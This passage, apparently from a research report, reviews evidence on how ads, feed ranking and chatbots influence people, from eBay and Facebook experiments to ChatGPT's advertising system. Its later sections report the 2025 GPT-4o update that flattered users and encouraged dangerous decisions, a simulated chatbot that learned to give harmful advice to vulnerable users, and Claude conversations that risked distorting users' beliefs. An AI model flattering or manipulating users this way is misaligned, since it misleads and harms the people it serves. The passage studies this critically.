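eBay paid for advertisements on searches such as "eBay shoes", although people who typed them were probably going to visit eBay anyway. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis found in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015) that when eBay stopped these advertisements on some search engines, clicks on ordinary search results, which were free to eBay, replaced 99.5 per cent of the lost clicks.

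eBay stopped advertising on searches that don't mention its name, such as "used guitar", in about 30 per cent of American regional markets for two months. Sales there hardly fell, although these advertisements had seemed more likely to reach new customers than those on searches that mention eBay. Blake and colleagues estimate that the company lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent on the type of advertisement it had stopped. Estimates that simply compared spending with sales had put the return above 1,000 per cent.

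The advertisements influenced people who had never or seldom bought from eBay, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who would have come anyway. A little-known shop might benefit much more from advertising, because fewer people would find it otherwise.

### Why advertisers struggle to measure returns

Most advertisers know less than eBay does about the returns on their advertising. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms had spent $2.8 million on advertisements. Lewis and Rao had both worked at Yahoo, which ran the campaigns.

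An earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical campaign. It costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as profit. To earn a 25 per cent return, the campaign must raise profit by 17.5 cents per person, and therefore sales by 35 cents. But most people buy nothing during the campaign, while a few spend hundreds of dollars. Sales average $7 per person, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of $75.

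With N people in each group, the standard error of the difference in average sales, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is

75 × √(2/N) dollars

With a million people in each group, this is about 11 cents, so the experiment can detect an effect of 35 cents. But a campaign that only breaks even raises sales by 28 cents, and the experiment can't reliably tell 28 cents from 35. The table applies the formula to experiments of different sizes, using a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate.

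| People in the experiment | Chance of detecting that the advertisements did anything | Chance of telling a 25% return from breaking even |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 26% | 8% |
| 2 million | 95% | 16% |
| 41 million | Almost 100% | 91% |

Only three of the 25 real experiments could reliably distinguish a 50 per cent return from breaking even. The median campaign's confidence interval for its return was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a retailer whose best estimate was a 20 per cent profit couldn't rule out a substantial loss.

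Showing someone an advertisement costs so little that a company can profit even if the advertisement influences very few people. With the same figures and an average purchase of $70, about one person in ten would buy something without the campaign, and a 25 per cent return would require one extra buyer in every 200 people. The persuasion rate would be roughly half of one per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the chatbot that recommended free books.

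Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't, without random assignment, can badly misstate the advertisement's effect. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an advertisement costs half a cent per person and each sale earns $30, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If targeting selects people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that existing difference is 600 times the effect of the advertisement. A difference of one percentage point would still be 60 times the effect.

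The president of comScore, which supplies data to advertisers, nevertheless recommended this comparison in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2008 and reported that advertisements had improved results by 300 per cent. Lewis and Rao reply that if this were true, advertisements should have cost at least ten times as much as they did.

### Claims that the industry oversells its power

Some critics conclude that fears about online influence rest on the industry's own sales pitch. Susser and Grimaldi discuss this view at length in *Measuring Automated Influence* (2021). The writer Cory Doctorow argues in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that technology companies exaggerate their power to persuade and that their real power comes from monopoly. Tim Hwang, a former Google employee, compares online advertising to an overpriced financial asset in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020).

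The eBay results support these critics, since a large company with plenty of data had paid for advertisements that mostly reached people who were coming anyway. Lewis and Rao's results support them only in part, because the noise prevents anyone from proving either that a campaign worked or that it failed.

Evidence on personality targeting is also weaker than it first appears. Susser and Grimaldi describe a study that reached over 3.5 million people, in which advertisements matched to psychological traits were nearly 50 per cent more effective than generic ones, but fewer than 1 per cent of the people who saw them bought anything. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) pointed out that Facebook's software, rather than chance, had influenced who saw each version, so the groups may have differed from the start.

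Susser and Grimaldi reply to the critics that 1 per cent of millions of people is still a lot. They add that some harms, such as the loss of privacy when a company collects data to target an advertisement, occur whether or not the advertisement works. The critics have usually attacked claims about targeted advertising, and it is often unclear whether they also doubt the power of recommender systems.

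### Political advertisements before the 2020 election

Twitter banned political advertisements in 2019 because, its chief executive said, advertisers could use them to sway votes and affect millions of lives. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested this worry in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in some participants' feeds with other advertisements. For another group on Facebook, it replaced only the political advertisements that advertisers had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters.

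Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing these advertisements for other users had no detectable effect on their political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations, trust in the election or opinions of Donald Trump. Removing only the targeted ones made no clear difference either. For most of these attitudes, the experiment ruled out average effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations.

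One reason may be that campaigns mostly weren't trying to change minds. They showed their advertisements mainly to their own supporters, and 46 per cent of the presidential advertisements asked for money, while 26 per cent tried to persuade.

The result for votes is less conclusive than the rest. Allcott and colleagues counted a vote for one candidate as 1, a vote for the other as −1 and anything else as 0. They estimate that seeing the advertisements gained each party 0.020 net votes per person among its own supporters, with a confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.042. Switching from one candidate to the other changes a person's score by 2, so 0.020 is equivalent to one person in 100 switching. The study would therefore not have detected the campaign that Benn and Lazar imagined, which changed one vote in 200.

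Online advertisements may also have been good value for campaigns. The experiment rules out gains of more than 30 net votes per $1,000 spent on presidential advertising, but online advertisements could still have matched television, which an earlier study estimated to gain about six net votes per $1,000. The advertisements can therefore be worth buying even if the two parties' gains cancel out.

Meta's involvement could raise doubts about these findings, although the lead academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta couldn't block publication. The study also covers only the last weeks of a prominent election, when most people had already decided how to vote.

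### Facebook users without advertisements

Since 2013, Facebook has kept advertisements out of the main feed of a randomly chosen 0.5 per cent of its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to measure how much advertisements bother people. In 2022 they offered 53,083 users in 13 countries a randomly chosen sum, from $5 to $100, to give up Facebook for a month. Some of those who accepted received the money if they stayed off Facebook, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

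The median user without advertisements would have wanted $31.95, and the median user with them $31.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, several of them Meta employees, conclude that either users don't much mind advertisements or the benefits, such as discovering products, make up for the annoyance. The second explanation fits Becker and Murphy's view that advertisements can be good or bad for the people who see them.

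At the time, Facebook earned an average of $3.18 a month from each user worldwide, which happened to be the smallest difference in value that the experiment had a good chance of detecting. The advertisements could therefore have cost users nearly that much without the researchers noticing.

The survey also measured how much people valued Facebook but didn't track what they had bought. Someone who overpaid for shoes because of an advertisement might still value Facebook as highly as before, especially if they hadn't realised their mistake. The experiment wasn't designed to detect this kind of harm, which glossy products cause in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

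Users who saw advertisements spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook. They may have left to visit advertisers' websites, or the advertisements may have displaced posts that would have kept them reading.

### Changing what people see in their feeds

Advertisements are a small part of what a platform shows, and Facebook has also experimented with the rest of the feed. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 people. For one week in January 2012, Facebook left some of friends' positive posts out of certain users' feeds and some negative posts out of other users' feeds.

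Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and users who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest of these changes was about one word in every thousand. Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread between people without their awareness, but they measured words rather than feelings. Users might have changed what they posted without feeling any different, for example because they thought it tactless to post about a holiday when their friends seemed unhappy.

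The experiment became notorious because Facebook hadn't asked the users for specific consent. The journal, PNAS, responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which acknowledged questions about informed consent and the opportunity to opt out. The experiment shows that a platform can slightly change what people write by altering their feed without their noticing.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first, for randomly chosen users, for three months around the 2020 election. The experiment included more than 23,000 people on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram, all of whom had agreed to take part.

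People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but Facebook users saw much less uncivil language. The chronological feed did not detectably change how polarised people were, how much they knew about politics or how they felt about the other party.

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that Facebook had introduced temporary emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. The ranked feed may therefore have shown less of this news than usual during part of the study. Because the experiment compared the chronological feed with this version, the results may apply less well to Facebook's ranking at other times.

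### What users click and what they say they want

A feed can hold people's attention without giving them what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied this on Twitter in February 2023. For about 800 users, they collected the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen and the newest posts from accounts the users followed, then asked the users about both sets.

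Of the political posts that the ranking chose, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the newest ones, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to another political group, compared with 38 per cent. Users said the political posts that the ranking chose made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer those posts to the newest ones. For posts of all kinds, they slightly preferred the ones that the ranking chose.

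When Milli and colleagues instead ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, angry and hostile posts became less common. But users also tended to favour posts from their own side, so this ranking might expose them less to other views. The study measured only immediate reactions to posts, so it can't show whether seeing angry posts for years changes people's politics.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested whether hostile posts change people's feelings over a slightly longer period. They built a browser extension that reordered posts on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved them up or down the feed.

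During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people used the extension for ten days. Those who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Each shift was about as large as three years of the long-term growth in hostility between the parties. But participants reported their feelings during the experiment or soon after it, and the effect may have faded once they stopped using the extension.

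### Why the newer results differ

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found evidence that ranking can change political views. The experiment randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change.

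The researchers attribute the difference to the accounts people followed while using the ranked feed. That feed promoted conservative posts, and some users began to follow conservative activists. When those users later switched to a chronological feed, it still included posts from those activists.

This helps reconcile the study with the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Most of those participants had used ranked feeds for years, so switching to a chronological feed couldn't undo what they had already learned or change which accounts they had followed. On X, too, switching the ranking off had little effect. The 2020 results are therefore good evidence that turning off a ranked feed doesn't change people's politics within three months, but weak evidence that the feed never influenced them.

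| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked feed switched off for three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Ranked feed switched on for seven weeks | More conservative views on some issues |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Ranked feed switched off for seven weeks | No comparable change |
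| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved up or down for ten days | About two points colder or warmer towards the other party |

Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the other party, while Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on such feelings in either direction. The results may differ because the browser extension targeted hostile posts, while switching a whole ranking system on or off changes many things at once, some of which may offset each other. Most Facebook feeds also contain much less politics than a typical feed on X, and the companies rank posts differently. A result from one platform in one year may not hold on another platform or in another year.

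The experiments changed time spent on platforms more consistently than they changed attitudes. The chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about a fifth, and even advertisements changed it by nearly a tenth. We would expect this if engagement optimisation works, since platforms train their feeds to increase use rather than to move users towards a particular opinion. Closing an app is also easier than changing a political opinion, which may depend on family, work and decades of experience.

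### Habit and self-control

People may spend more time on a platform because they enjoy it or because they struggle to stop. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to separate these two explanations through an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They measured participants' use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers paid one group $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use of these apps over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes a day less. This suggests that using the apps makes people want to use them more later.

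Another group could set daily time limits on their phones but were not paid to use them less. The limits they chose reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. People who were happy with their habits would have no reason to set such limits. Using these results and an economic model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

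The 31 per cent figure assumes that when people plan to use Instagram for an hour but stay for two, their plan better reflects what they want. Carroll and colleagues faced the same problem when they chose a baseline for simulated users. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the excess use comes from ranking, since people also watch more television and eat more chocolate than they intend.

These results partly contradict the argument from impaired correction. Many participants noticed that they used their phones more than they wanted to, and cut back when they had a convenient tool. But they were only partly aware of the problem, since they tended to underestimate how much they would use the apps in future. Excessive phone use is also easier to notice than a gradual change in one's opinions, because a phone can record how many hours it is used.

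### Large effects on a few people

A small average effect can mean that everyone changed a little or that a few people changed a lot. Suppose political advertisements moved one person in 50 by two standard deviations, roughly from the middle of the population to its most extreme 2 or 3 per cent, and no one else. The average effect would be 0.04 standard deviations, which Allcott and colleagues' experiment, with its limit of 0.043, might not detect. On a platform with 200 million users, 4 million people would have changed by that much.

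No one has shown that advertisements do this. But in Williams and colleagues' simulation, the share of vulnerable users was also one in 50, and the chatbot learned to give harmful advice only to them. A system that adapts to individuals could cause harm that does not show up in an average.

Researchers can look for people who are unusually affected by examining subgroups. Allcott and colleagues checked undecided voters and people likely to see the most political advertisements, and found no significant effects on their attitudes or votes. This makes large hidden effects less likely in those groups. Subgroup analysis can't find people who share a vulnerability the researchers didn't measure, such as a recent bereavement. People in crisis may also be less willing to join a study, and almost anyone who sees the invitation in their feed can ignore it.

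The eBay experiments found a harmless form of this uneven response. The advertisements influenced new customers but barely affected regular ones.

### Slow change

Gradual effects are hard to detect in short experiments, even with tens of thousands of participants. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans' preference for their own party over the other has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Even if political advertisements on Facebook caused growth at this rate, which is unrealistic, six weeks of them would add only about 0.0024 standard deviations. The smallest effect that the experiment could rule out was far larger, at 0.043.

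The experiment therefore provides evidence against rapid polarisation by advertisements but almost none about a steady drift over ten years. Researchers also can't assume that a short-term effect will keep growing, since it may be largest in the first week.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study is unusual because Facebook showed the same people no advertisements for years. Keeping a similar group permanently on a chronological feed could help test Russell's claim that recommender systems change what people want. The company would have to recruit users when they joined, before the ranked feed had influenced whom they followed, and survey them over the years.

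### Changing one person's feed

In these experiments, researchers randomly choose people to lose a feed or an advertisement while nearly everyone else keeps it. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2024) paid people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks instead of just changing their feeds. Without Facebook, people knew less about general news and may have believed less online misinformation. Their political participation fell, mainly because they did less online. But they still talked to friends who used Facebook, read newspapers that competed for clicks there and chose between candidates who had campaigned there.

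If social media has changed how politicians speak or which news stories get written, it has affected the treatment and control groups alike, so comparing them does not measure that effect. Similarly, taking away one resident's car would not show how cars change a city, because the suburbs and motorways would remain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the same point about their own study. If Facebook dropped all advertisements, it would need another source of income, and small companies might struggle to find customers. They cite evidence that when digital advertising became less effective, American markets became more concentrated and prices rose. Removing advertisements for everyone could therefore be worse for users than removing them for one person, though it might give companies less reason to collect personal data.

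How much money people want for leaving a platform can depend on whether others leave too. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American university students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed. The average was $59. But the students would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave together. Many apparently used TikTok partly because being the only one without it would be worse. Facebook users might likewise want $31 to leave on their own and still prefer that fewer people used it.

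## Records of how deployed products influence their users

Researchers who can't run a field experiment on a product can still learn about it from company announcements, leaked documents, court cases and their own measurements. ChatGPT's advertisements are among the newest products to examine this way, but most public information about them comes from OpenAI, which earns money from the ads.

### ChatGPT's advertising business

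OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026, placing them below ChatGPT's answers on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. It charged about $60 for a thousand views, roughly the price of premium television advertising, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game. Now what?* At first it showed so few advertisements that advertisers struggled to spend their budgets. Digiday's *As OpenAI's ChatGPT ad delivery improves* describes one buyer who had committed $250,000 but spent only $2,500 in four weeks.

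In May, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT advertisers bid for clicks as well as views, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that by 31 August, most campaigns either bid for clicks or asked it to optimise for an outcome such as a purchase.

OpenAI also announced that day that advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. With more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week, this is about 8 cents a month per user, compared with $3.18 for Facebook in 2022. One reason is that many users see no advertisements. OpenAI doesn't show them to subscribers to its Plus, Pro and business plans or to anyone it identifies as under 18. Even among eligible users, only 43.4 per cent in the United States and 27.8 per cent in Mexico were seeing advertisements, according to outside estimates in Digiday's *In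 graphic detail* (2026).

OpenAI has a strong incentive to raise these figures. Digiday's *OpenAI is already building the org chart of a mature ad business* (2026) cites a report that the company aimed to earn $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030. The 2030 target works out to about $7 a month from each of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). To reach it, OpenAI would have to show many more advertisements, make each one more effective, or both.

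Advertisers' spending has also shifted towards financial services, where an unsuitable product could do more harm than an unsuitable e-book. A research firm estimates that financial services' share of American advertising spending on ChatGPT rose from 2 to 13 per cent between April and September, while shopping's share fell from 38 to 20 per cent. The estimates don't show which financial products people saw or bought.

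The revenue figure comes from a company that has filed to sell shares to the public. It also measures how much advertisers spent, which may be very different from how much they influenced anyone, as eBay's experience with search advertisements shows. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost plans. It can show whether some groups see more advertising than others, but not whether the advertising changes what they buy.

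### How the system chooses an advertisement

In October 2026 two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described the advertising system in *How we built ChatGPT’s novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. According to the summary in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, it works as follows:

1. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and infers what the user might want. If the user has left personalisation on, it also considers non-sensitive information from past conversations.
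2. The orchestrator writes one or more search queries.
3. The system uses these queries to find possible advertisements, which it filters and scores.
4. The best candidates enter an auction that selects the winner and sets the price. The system can also decide to show nothing.

For example, a user might ask about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator could then search for "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* gives the example of someone who wants help formatting a résumé and sees an ad for a graphic design service.

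The system can therefore advertise to people who haven't said that they want to buy anything. OpenAI earns the same from a click whether the hiker already needed shoes or only wanted them because of the advertisement. Its advertising product lead, Asad Awan, told AdExchanger that the company doesn't use advertisements to keep people on ChatGPT longer, which would distinguish its advertising from engagement optimisation. But a system can learn which advertisements change behaviour without lengthening conversations.

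The auction resembles the search auctions described earlier. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In some campaigns, OpenAI optimises for conversions but charges for clicks. It still has a reason to care about sales, because advertisers can bid more per click when more clicks lead to sales. If a shop earns $40 from each sale, a click is worth 40 cents when one in 100 leads to a sale and 80 cents when two do.

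OpenAI has to track people after they leave ChatGPT to find out which ad clicks lead to sales. *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* reports on data captured from the phones of consenting research participants. Shops' websites ran an OpenAI program that reported which products visitors viewed. A cookie, a small file stored by the browser, could link these visits to the original ad for 30 days.

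The same investigation recorded six advertisements shown to one account, each in a different conversation. Most fitted the topic, such as a Great Wall tour when the user asked about tours of Beijing. But when the user was planning a trip to the Great Wall and the Forbidden City, ChatGPT showed an advertisement for Chinese food delivery. Six advertisements are far too few to measure how well the system works, though the food delivery advertisement suggests early matching could be crude.

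OpenAI now also lets advertisers upload email addresses and phone numbers to target specific customers, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. This is somewhat at odds with a remark by Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI vice-president, quoted in Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*, that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less" than what they are trying to do.

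### Whether advertisements affect the answers

OpenAI promises that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it told AdExchanger that the orchestrator works separately from the part of the system that writes them. If so, ChatGPT should avoid the problem in the study of drug advertisements, where models read an advertisement before recommending a treatment. The captured phone data is consistent with this separation, because the advertisements arrived as separate items alongside the answer's text.

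That data shows how ChatGPT delivers advertisements, but not how OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers. A company could notice that answers containing product comparisons bring in more advertising revenue, and train its chatbot to offer more comparisons. The advertising business would then affect the answers even though no individual advertisement did. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this, but having separate software for advertisements wouldn't prevent it.

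Researchers could ask the same questions many times on accounts with and without advertisements and compare the answers. This might reveal whether an advertisement affects the conversation around it, but it would miss any change in training that affected every account.

OpenAI also doesn't plan to show advertisers the conversations or search queries behind their advertisements. This protects users' privacy, but it leaves OpenAI as the only party that can readily match advertisements with conversations on a large scale. The problem resembles Benn and Lazar's example of the only company that can test the water. Digiday's *‘There’s two ways to build these platforms’* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI was vague even about independent checks of the advertisements themselves.

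OpenAI already seems to have narrowed one of its early promises. It originally said that advertisements were not eligible to appear near topics "like health, mental health or politics". By October, Datta was describing a model trained to distinguish people discussing their own mental health, who should see no advertisements, from people learning about mental illness, who might. The distinction is reasonable, but software has to make it from the text alone, and a student asking about depression may also be depressed. At a million requests a minute, a filter that made one mistake in 10,000 would make 100 mistakes a minute.

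The labels have also become less prominent. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that advertisements first appeared in a shaded box with an obvious "sponsored" label at the top. A later version had only a small label at the side, without the box. An OpenAI spokesperson said people "shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad". AdExchanger described the design but didn't test whether users noticed the label, so its report doesn't show how many people now mistake advertisements for part of the answer.

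OpenAI may well keep its main promise, since it would lose a great deal if users stopped trusting ChatGPT. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that Benji Shomair, OpenAI's head of monetisation, said the company had refused some requests from partners. But other companies have broken similar promises. In 2011, Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, over its privacy promises. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica later obtained data on up to 87 million people through a quiz app.

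During the 2026 Super Bowl, Anthropic ran commercials that promoted its pledge to keep Claude free of advertisements and mocked chatbots that interrupt advice with sales pitches. Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. Some people may have downloaded it because they wanted a chatbot without advertisements, and others because they found the commercials funny.

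### Chatbots that represent advertisers

In *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which are chatbots that represent businesses. After clicking an advertisement, a user can start a labelled conversation with the business's agent. Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026) gives the example of a shopper asking whether a dining table would fit in a room or how to look after its finish. The advertiser chooses the information the agent uses, such as a product list or help pages.

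OpenAI has since let eligible businesses in some other countries create agents and use them in advertisements, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Colleen Coulter, who works on OpenAI's advertising business, called sponsored agents the future of advertising designed for AI.

These agents are less deceptive than the chatbot with concealed instructions in the bookshop experiment, because users choose to talk to them and can see whom they represent, as they can with a car salesperson. But the bookshop's chatbots kept much of their influence even with labels and a warning. The comparison isn't exact, because those chatbots also seemed to be helping people choose from a whole catalogue.

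OpenAI's promise that advertisements don't affect ChatGPT's answers doesn't cover what a sponsored agent tells a customer. A furniture company's agent might describe its own table accurately and never mention that the same table costs less elsewhere. The user could return to ChatGPT and ask for a comparison, which is easier than getting away from a salesperson in a showroom. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment showing how often people do this, or whether the agents lead people to buy things they later regret.

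### Reports of weak sales

So far, ChatGPT's advertisements don't seem to sell especially well. Digiday cites a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze that uses data from online shops.

| Source of visits | Visits that led to a purchase | Revenue per visit for US advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| Paid ChatGPT advertisements | 0.37% | $0.89 |
| Paid Google search advertisements | 1.17% | $2.45 |

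OpenAI recommends that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. A shop that paid $3 for a click and received 89 cents in revenue from it would lose $2.11 before counting the cost of its goods. The real loss could be smaller, because the auction may charge less than the maximum bid, some customers may return to buy later, and faulty tracking could hide sales. About 60,000 advertisers were active in early October, although more than 100,000 had tried the system by later that month. High costs might help explain the difference.

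Other results look better for ChatGPT advertisements. One agency's client found that they worked almost as efficiently as Google advertisements on searches that didn't name its brand. OpenAI reports that one online shop earned three dollars in sales for every dollar it spent on advertising. OpenAI chose this example, and the figure may include sales to people who would have bought anyway.

A low rate of purchases doesn't prove that ChatGPT's advertisements influence people less than Google's do. eBay found that search advertisements can get credit for sales they didn't cause. Someone asking ChatGPT about a hiking trip may be less likely to buy than someone searching Google, but easier to influence. OpenAI could measure its advertisements' influence by withholding them from randomly chosen users, as Facebook does.

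### Facebook's change to meaningful social interactions

Older products have left more detailed records. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. It said these interactions would be better for people than passively watching videos. Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show that the company was also worried that users were posting and commenting less.

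Hagey and Horwitz (*Wall Street Journal*, 2021) described Facebook's new scoring system in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or simple reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook also adjusted the points according to how close the people involved were.

Suppose one post gets 100 likes and another gets 20 likes and five long comments from people arguing about immigration. Without the adjustments, the first scores 100 and the second scores 170. The scoring system rewards an argument as much as a friendly conversation because it counts comments regardless of whether people are glad they wrote them.

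Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. European political parties told the company that they had responded by posting more attacks on their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 per cent. Employees proposed ways to lessen the problem. Mark Zuckerberg was reluctant to adopt any that would significantly reduce the interactions the system was designed to increase, but the company did change how it ranked political and health posts.

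Merrill and Oremus (2021) of the *Washington Post* reported a clearer test in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Facebook gradually reduced the weight of the angry reaction and in 2020 set it to zero. According to the documents, people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall. If that is right, some of the harm came from a choice that the company could reverse without reducing people's activity.

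These documents are valuable because employees wrote them for colleagues rather than the public. But Haugen selected them, and they include opinions and preliminary findings as well as experiments. The Polish party had only its own estimate, and it may have had other reasons to become more negative. The documents therefore don't show how much the 2018 change affected anyone's political views.

They do provide evidence of an effect on politicians, which experiments on individual feeds would miss. If the ranking led parties to write angrier posts, it did so indirectly, by changing what they gained from each kind of post, and the parties then tried to influence voters directly.

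### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising bad ideas and encouraging people who seemed to be making dangerous decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had happened. During training, a model learns from reward signals, which are scores for its answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

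The tests before release missed the problem. The model scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It decided to trust the positive results, which it later said was the wrong decision.

The episode resembles the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot trained on ratings learned to tell people what they wanted to hear. It confirms that a major company trained a model on such ratings and released it with this behavior. But the explanation comes from OpenAI, which didn't publish the training data or an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI also didn't measure how many users made worse decisions because of the flattery.

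The quick withdrawal is evidence that people can notice direct influence. Many users found the praise ridiculous and said so publicly. But they noticed because the change was sudden and affected everyone. A model that became slightly more flattering each month might attract far fewer complaints.

### Distorted judgement in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler influence in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used Claude to classify the conversations so that researchers wouldn't have to read people's private messages. Two of the study's four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

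The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's unfounded belief that others were persecuting them, declare that a user's partner was manipulative, or write a message to the partner that the user then sent word for word. The table shows how often the researchers found a severe risk of each kind.

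| Possible effect on the user | Frequency of severe cases | Cases per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | About 770 |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | 1 in 2,100 | About 480 |
| Actions that conflict with the user's values | 1 in 6,000 | About 170 |

Milder cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Severe cases were rare, but at a rate of about 1 in 1,300, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations would have about 77,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

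Users rated conversations that carried these risks higher than other conversations. When there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's judgement or sent a message it had written, ratings were lower than usual, and some users expressed regret. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations well. This fits the argument from impaired correction, because the people most misled about reality were also the least likely to complain.

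The rates measure potential for harm rather than harm itself. The researchers usually couldn't see what people believed before a conversation or did after it. Someone who asked Claude to write a difficult message might otherwise have copied a friend's wording. The results also depend on Claude's ability to recognise problems in its own conversations. Some of the researchers worked for Anthropic.

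In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The users who gave ratings or the subjects they discussed may have changed, so the increase doesn't prove that Claude became worse. But Claude carries no advertisements, so the study suggests that removing advertising wouldn't remove every risk of direct influence.

### Addictive design in court and under investigation

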